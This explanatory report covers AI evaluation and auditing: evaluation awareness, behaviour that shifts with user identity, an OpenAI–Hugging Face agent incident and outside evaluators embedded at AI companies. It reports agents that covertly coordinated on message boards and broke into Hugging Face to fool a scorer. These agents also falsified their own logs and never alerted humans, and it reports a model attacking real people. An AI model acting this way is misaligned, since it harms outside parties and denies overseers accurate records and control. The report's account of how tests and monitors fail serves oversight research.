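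Apollo had a similar problem with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it mentioned much more often that it was being tested, which lowered Apollo's confidence in the improvement. When Apollo asked Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It weakens a clean result because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing. Suppose a model takes a share *a* of its test runs for tests. If it misbehaves at rate *q* in those runs and at rate *u* in the others, the tester sees an overall rate of

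*r* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)*u*

If a model recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest, the tester would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of all tests. Customers would probably see a rate closer to 5%.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. But if a tester relied only on runs where the model did not consider it, 1,000 runs would leave about 40. Finding no failures in 40 runs shows only that the failure rate is probably below 7.5%, by the 3/*n* rule.

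The same arithmetic suggests that the awareness Astra expressed does not fully explain its improvement. Even if it recognised 51% of the runs in the data-label test and behaved perfectly in all of them, an overall rate of 0.17% would mean a rate of about 0.35% in the others, still far below 36%. Either the model had improved a great deal or it had recognised many more tests than it mentioned. Apollo could not rule out the second possibility, so its caution was justified.

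Testers most need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had examined the model's internals during automated audits and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The figure doesn't show whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

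When a model may think a test is fake, bad results are much better evidence than good ones, because a model that mistakes a real setting for a fake one can do real damage. In the July incident at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the setting is fake.

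### Models that recognise the tester

A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study for Transluce in which they gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. Seventy were well-known people in AI, 70 had the same employers but invented names, 70 were celebrities from other fields and 70 were ordinary Americans. The setting was realistic because the coding tool Claude Code shows the model the email address on the user's account.

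The differences were small on average. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The differences were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had intended these differences or that the people named had sought them.

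They then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the fall was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models almost never did. Their behaviour still changed, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would miss the effect.

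The study mostly measured models' self-reports and found no effect on several pilot tasks with more objective answers, so it doesn't show that famous auditors get falsely reassuring results. But a safety researcher who logs in under their own name may not be testing quite the same behaviour that a customer gets. They can avoid this fairly easily by repeating the test under several ordinary identities.

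Making the tests themselves more realistic is harder. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) included changes meant to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests, and in one set of coding tasks built on Petri, models did little better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging for coding, but it is less clear how to fake a convincing opportunity to do something catastrophic, since such opportunities are so rare in real use that one would itself suggest a test.

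### Taking the test onto the road

Products that behave differently under test were a problem in the car industry before they were one in AI. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable exhaust analysers to two Volkswagen diesels and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and it ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The company admitted this in September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published their results.

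Auditors of AI systems can also measure the same thing inside and outside the official test and look for a gap, but the comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas evaluation awareness can arise from training without anyone intending it. The road test was also easier to disguise, because the researchers needed only a car and an analyser that didn't change anything the software was checking. A chatbot reads every word that a tester sends, so the content of a test can reveal that it is a test.

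Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that nobody can trust test environments alone, and that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). In practice, auditors would examine a random selection of real conversations. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study of user identity, objects that such sampling doesn't help people anticipate new problems.

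Steinhardt is right that sampling comes too late for some harms, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. But auditors can use Chiodo's proposal to check whether the tests predict what happens in real use. If a model flatters users in 2% of test conversations and 20% of real ones, the test is poor, and the auditor has reason to doubt its results on rarer harms as well.

Access is the larger obstacle. Unlike Grok's images on X, most conversations with chatbots are private, and only the company holds them. An auditor would need the company's cooperation, a way to protect users' privacy, and some assurance that the company had not chosen the sample. Finding rare failures would also take so much reading that the auditor would probably have to rely on another AI model to do it.

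## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders read a large set of its private records after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said the intruders were agents it had been testing. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR were joined on contract by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August.

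### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. But agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found they could leave messages for each other in an internal system they all used.

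By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The agents reached private database records and private repositories before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

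Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer, so they searched for information about the scorer, including on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

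Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but most of them carried on. Of 533 agents using the message board well before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did so. At least 96 agents, about 7% of those examined, also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

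### Six days on site

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each visit changed the report a great deal.

| Visit | Agents' transcripts available | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The full set of messages arrived late on the last day; the investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
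| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | They sorted the messages into basic types but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they found that most of the attack was missing from their transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They could trace nearly every message to the agent that wrote it, so they could piece together the agents' large joint projects, and they discovered the falsified records |

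OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

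For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their set, although for six of those they could not find the exact action that wrote the message. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages from agents outside the set could still be nearly 5%. The check also did not cover agents that communicated only by other routes, but the investigators' scans suggested that those routes carried a small minority of the traffic.

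This test takes little effort, and other auditors could copy it. They would need two sets of records that the company did not select in the same way, so that they could use one to find gaps in the other. The test worked here because OpenAI handed over the whole message board. An investigator who had received only the selected transcripts would have had nothing to compare them with.

The investigators initially thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

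### Relying on one of the models involved

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

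These AI readers were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding label. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the plan.

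Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could of the well over a thousand pages of analysis their AI readers produced. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they say they are not confident that they would have. This weakens the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans more than it weakens the message count, which doesn't depend on an AI reader's judgment of motives. The deception finding depends heavily on that judgment, and an overly charitable reader would also conclude that deception was rare.

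Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model, such as Claude. That would probably have helped, because a different model would also make mistakes but would be less likely to make the same ones as the agents under investigation. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model after the incident, so the investigators could read what it had done but could not question it or run experiments to learn what would make it do the same thing again.

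OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, but it gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free API credits to run the AI readers and raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. By early August, OpenAI's own inquiry had searched more than 7 billion logs, using computing time that outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). On those figures, the outside investigators' credits were worth between 3% and 10% of the computing time OpenAI used in its own inquiry.

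### The questions outside the agreement

The agreement set seven questions. Six were about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

The answer to the seventh question was yes, because an impossible task pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat. This does not fully explain why these models responded by attacking a company, and the investigation's scope excluded how that tendency arose in training. The investigators also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

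OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators saw began on 7 July. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. That is reasonable for a study of that attack, but OpenAI had disclosed, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The outside investigators did not examine the use of the message boards or the later compromises.

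The most awkward omission is how OpenAI handled the agents' activity in the days just before the attack. According to the timeline in Wijk and colleagues' report, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, when they were already leaving each other messages there. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, wiped the messages and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents had a new message board running the next day. An investigator would want to know who approved the restart, what they knew, and why the fix failed so quickly, but the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and repair plans.

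OpenAI conceded part of this. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company as saying that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response." This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

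### What the outsiders added

Hugging Face could describe what an intruder did on its servers, but it could not see the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had all the records and published a 37-page report on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers the failed safeguards and the planned repairs, which the outside investigators were not allowed to assess. But it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, which the blogger thezvi criticizes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) found that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew, and was astonished by the outside investigators' report.

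The outside investigators' largest addition was an explanation of the agents' motive. They found that the agents already had the test answers and were mainly trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Early news coverage had described an AI that escaped to steal the answers. The finding suggests that guarding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. The report also documents how the agents recruited and directed one another. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

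The two reports should not count as independent confirmation of each other. OpenAI drew on the outside investigators' work in writing its own report, and the investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

### Redactions, and what the investigators held back

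The agreement let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work in general, and let OpenAI remove any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The missing context matters because one would look for the cause in the model's training.

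The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is a good practice because it tells readers roughly where important material is missing, and a company that insisted on hiding such material would have to accept a public notice that it had done so.

Such a notice cannot cover what investigators decide not to write. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they say they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

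Few auditors would admit this in print, and METR deserves credit for doing so. It takes no money from AI companies, but it still has a conflict of interest because it needs them to grant it access in the future. The pressure to keep that access probably affected the tone more than the facts, since the published facts already reflect badly on OpenAI. Readers still can't tell which sentences would have been more critical without it.

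### Whether it was independent

One LessWrong commenter wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense." The commenter argued that OpenAI could edit the text, and could refuse access after the next incident if it disliked this report, so it got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators but blamed the terms of the investigation. Another commenter objected to the size of the team and the narrow scope, and compared the investigation to a cover-up.

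The investigators defend the inquiry by arguing that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called it an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, gave them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and made nine researchers available for questions. When the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back, although they had offered to publish a report that described the gaps.

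The label "cover-up" is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI let the investigators publish about its agents. The terms also didn't stop them from saying in public how serious they thought the incident was. In the same week, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

The critics are right about the company, though, because the agreement excluded every question that might have led to a finding against OpenAI's managers. The report is strong evidence about how the agents behaved, subject to the caveats about the AI readers, but it can't support any conclusion about whether OpenAI had been careless. Nobody inspected the company's conduct, so OpenAI shouldn't get credit for passing an inspection.

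### How air-crash investigators work

The commenter who denied that the report was independent asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB gets its powers from law, so it doesn't have to negotiate for them. In *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, Arnold and Llerena also called for an agency that could investigate AI incidents fully.

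| | OpenAI incident | US air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders investigate | OpenAI chose to invite them | The law requires an investigation |
| Dates and questions | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | The NTSB decides |
| Records and witnesses | OpenAI supplied them on request | The NTSB can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Tests | OpenAI had deactivated the main model | The NTSB decides what to test and who does it |
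| Published text | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB decides, with legal limits on trade secrets and cockpit recordings |

The NTSB's staff can't know every part of every aircraft, so it makes the manufacturer and the airline parties to the investigation and uses their engineers. An AI agency would depend on developers' staff in the same way, perhaps even more. But the NTSB stays in charge and can cut off a company's access to the investigation's information, whereas at OpenAI only the company could have cut off anyone's access. The NTSB did this to Boeing in 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about the investigation of a panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight.

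Aviation law also addresses OpenAI's concern about secrets. The NTSB cannot publish cockpit voice recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. It can publish a trade secret if necessary for safety, after giving the owner a chance to object. A similar rule for AI could protect a model's raw reasoning while letting an agency, rather than the developer, decide whether readers needed 30 quotations or 100.

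Legal power to compel cooperation could make staff less candid. OpenAI's researchers spoke freely to three people who could not punish anyone, but they might be more guarded with an official with a subpoena. Aviation law reduces this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them or fine a company. Compulsory powers would remove the pressure that the METR and Redwood investigators described, because a company that disliked one report could not refuse the next inquiry.

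An AI agency would need money for computing as well as for lawyers and investigators. The $400,000 in credits paid for six days of analysis covering one week of events, and even then the investigators read only part of the results from several of their searches. NTSB investigations of major crashes commonly take a year or more.

The incident has brought the subject to Congress, where METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed to let METR and three other organisations work inside the company, but that arrangement is voluntary too.

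## Outside reviewers and evaluators inside AI companies

The inquiry at OpenAI lasted six days and dealt with one incident. METR supplied two of the three investigators, and by then it had spent most of a year widening its access to AI companies. In October 2025 it reviewed a document in which Anthropic argued that its models were safe. In early 2026 it assessed four companies at once, and by October 2026 six of its staff were working inside Anthropic.

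### Reviewing a written argument

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues step by step that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model might act on its own in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and an outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

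Someone reviewing a document can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence, but mostly has to trust the evidence itself. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR did receive more than the public: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked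 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that no one had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. So Anthropic was right about the risk, but its report had not shown it. This matters because a company that reasons this way about a harmless model may do the same with a dangerous one.

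Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published a second review to cover the expected changes, but told readers to rely on the original. This is good practice because otherwise the public would see only the corrected argument and not learn how weak the first one was.

Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, highlights the changes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those with aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An outsider who only read Anthropic's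 arguments could not have found the gap before Anthropic did.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists eight main claims about misalignment, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

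The latest review, from 5 November, covers automated research, and this time METR saw extensive private data as well as the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

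The disagreement matters because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so that the company has time to prepare. If a model crossed the threshold without Anthropic recognising it, the company lost some of that time. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model crossed it.

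### Four companies in one assessment

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. All four companies took part, but METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. It assessed each company as a whole and did not tie its work to a product launch, so it could also examine unreleased models.

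Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. It also told METR how its staff used AI, how it monitored its agents and how fast their abilities were growing. METR organised the evidence as a detective might:

- *Means*: what harmful things could the agents do?
- *Motive*: might they try?
- *Opportunity*: would they succeed, given the company's safeguards?

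A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity, so a company can rule one out by showing that any of the three is missing. Lack of means is probably the easiest to show, because testers can watch an agent fail, but that argument stops working as models improve. The company then has to show that its agents would not try or that it would stop them. Both are harder to prove, since a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and a monitor may have weaknesses that nobody has found.

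METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them withstand serious security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents showed some persistence of this kind when they quickly replaced the message board that staff had wiped. This wasn't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

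METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR usually had less freedom than this. In June, it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

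A large loophole let any company leave the project unannounced at any time before it approved the release of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company dropped out, and the four that stayed knew they could leave if they disliked their private report. METR reported redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer could not find out which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

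METR disclosed all this and said that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the design. One reader commented under the summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," which is a fair description of the bargaining position. The main conclusion still seems credible because METR published it even though it was unwelcome to all four companies.

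METR also tested some of the safeguards directly. At the suggestion of someone at Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise. In both exercises, the testers found weaknesses that the company had not, according to METR's *Updates*.

### The case for moving in

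Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A company may use a model internally for a long time before release, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning the model. And a model's awareness that it is being tested makes good results harder to trust.

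Apollo stands to gain work from its argument, but the Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for the first reason. Most of the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a test before public release would not have covered that model. Testing the final model is still useful because customers use that version.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to slow down. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that each company permanently host outside evaluators, with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

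### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

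METR's team at Anthropic has six people, who have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic did keep the right to redact.

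METR's review helped Anthropic find a gap in its own investigation before METR's team arrived. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But the wider search relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, so it has the same weakness as METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts at OpenAI.

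The first result of METR's deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks after the announcement and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

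Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because good evidence that a company has found ways to do AI research faster is likely to include clues about how. Automated research may therefore be the hardest subject to report on openly. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second opinion would be most useful when evidence is this uncertain, but nobody outside the two organisations can give one.

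For the October review of the misalignment section, METR saw little beyond the report itself, Anthropic had a veto, and the review appeared without redactions. In November METR saw far more, but the public saw much less of what METR relied on. Deeper access means the evaluator has to take less on trust from the company, but it can also mean that readers have to trust the evaluator more.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had raised the general problem of ensuring that the results of such access are useful in September. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Outsiders can't repeat a test if they can't see what the tester saw. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, or a government institute, read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees.

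### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

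| Evaluator | Team size | Duration | Access | Publication | What the company can redact | Staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six | Ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Non-public information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Team works in Anthropic's offices |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Yes, but with limits on whom it meets and what it publishes |
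| METR at OpenAI | – | First phase covers one training run | Samples of the model, its transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | None in its listed terms |
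| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | The internals of models | Findings as the work goes on | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Unlike the others, Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it fits the role the Frontier Model Forum describes as supplying expertise the developer lacks. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on them.

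METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It has more freedom to choose what to investigate, within that run and the agreed access. But OpenAI chose the run, so finding no misbehaviour there would be little evidence about the company's other training. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

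Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what it didn't get. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. The public won't get any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious omission after the Hugging Face attack.

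Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but says their access falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

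OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. But on the terms announced in November, Altman has not kept the promise, because an OpenAI employee does not need a board committee to settle which documents to read.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot comes closest to an audit in the strict sense because it will test whether four specific claims about OpenAI's models are true. The claims concern *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by undermining the safeguards on itself or its successors.

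1. *Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.* Apollo can compare versions of a model saved at different points in training, and examine the training data and the changes OpenAI made along the way. Its earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what users ask for. That isn't subversion, but it shows that training can pull a model away from its instructions.
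2. *Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.* This is weak evidence if the model recognises the tests, a problem Apollo already had with GPT-6 Astra.
3. *Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* One confirmed case would disprove this. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own records, so the claim may already be false unless its wording excludes test runs or earlier models.
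4. *The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* If a model could plan without leaving traces in its reasoning, finding no attempts in tests or internal use would be much less reassuring.

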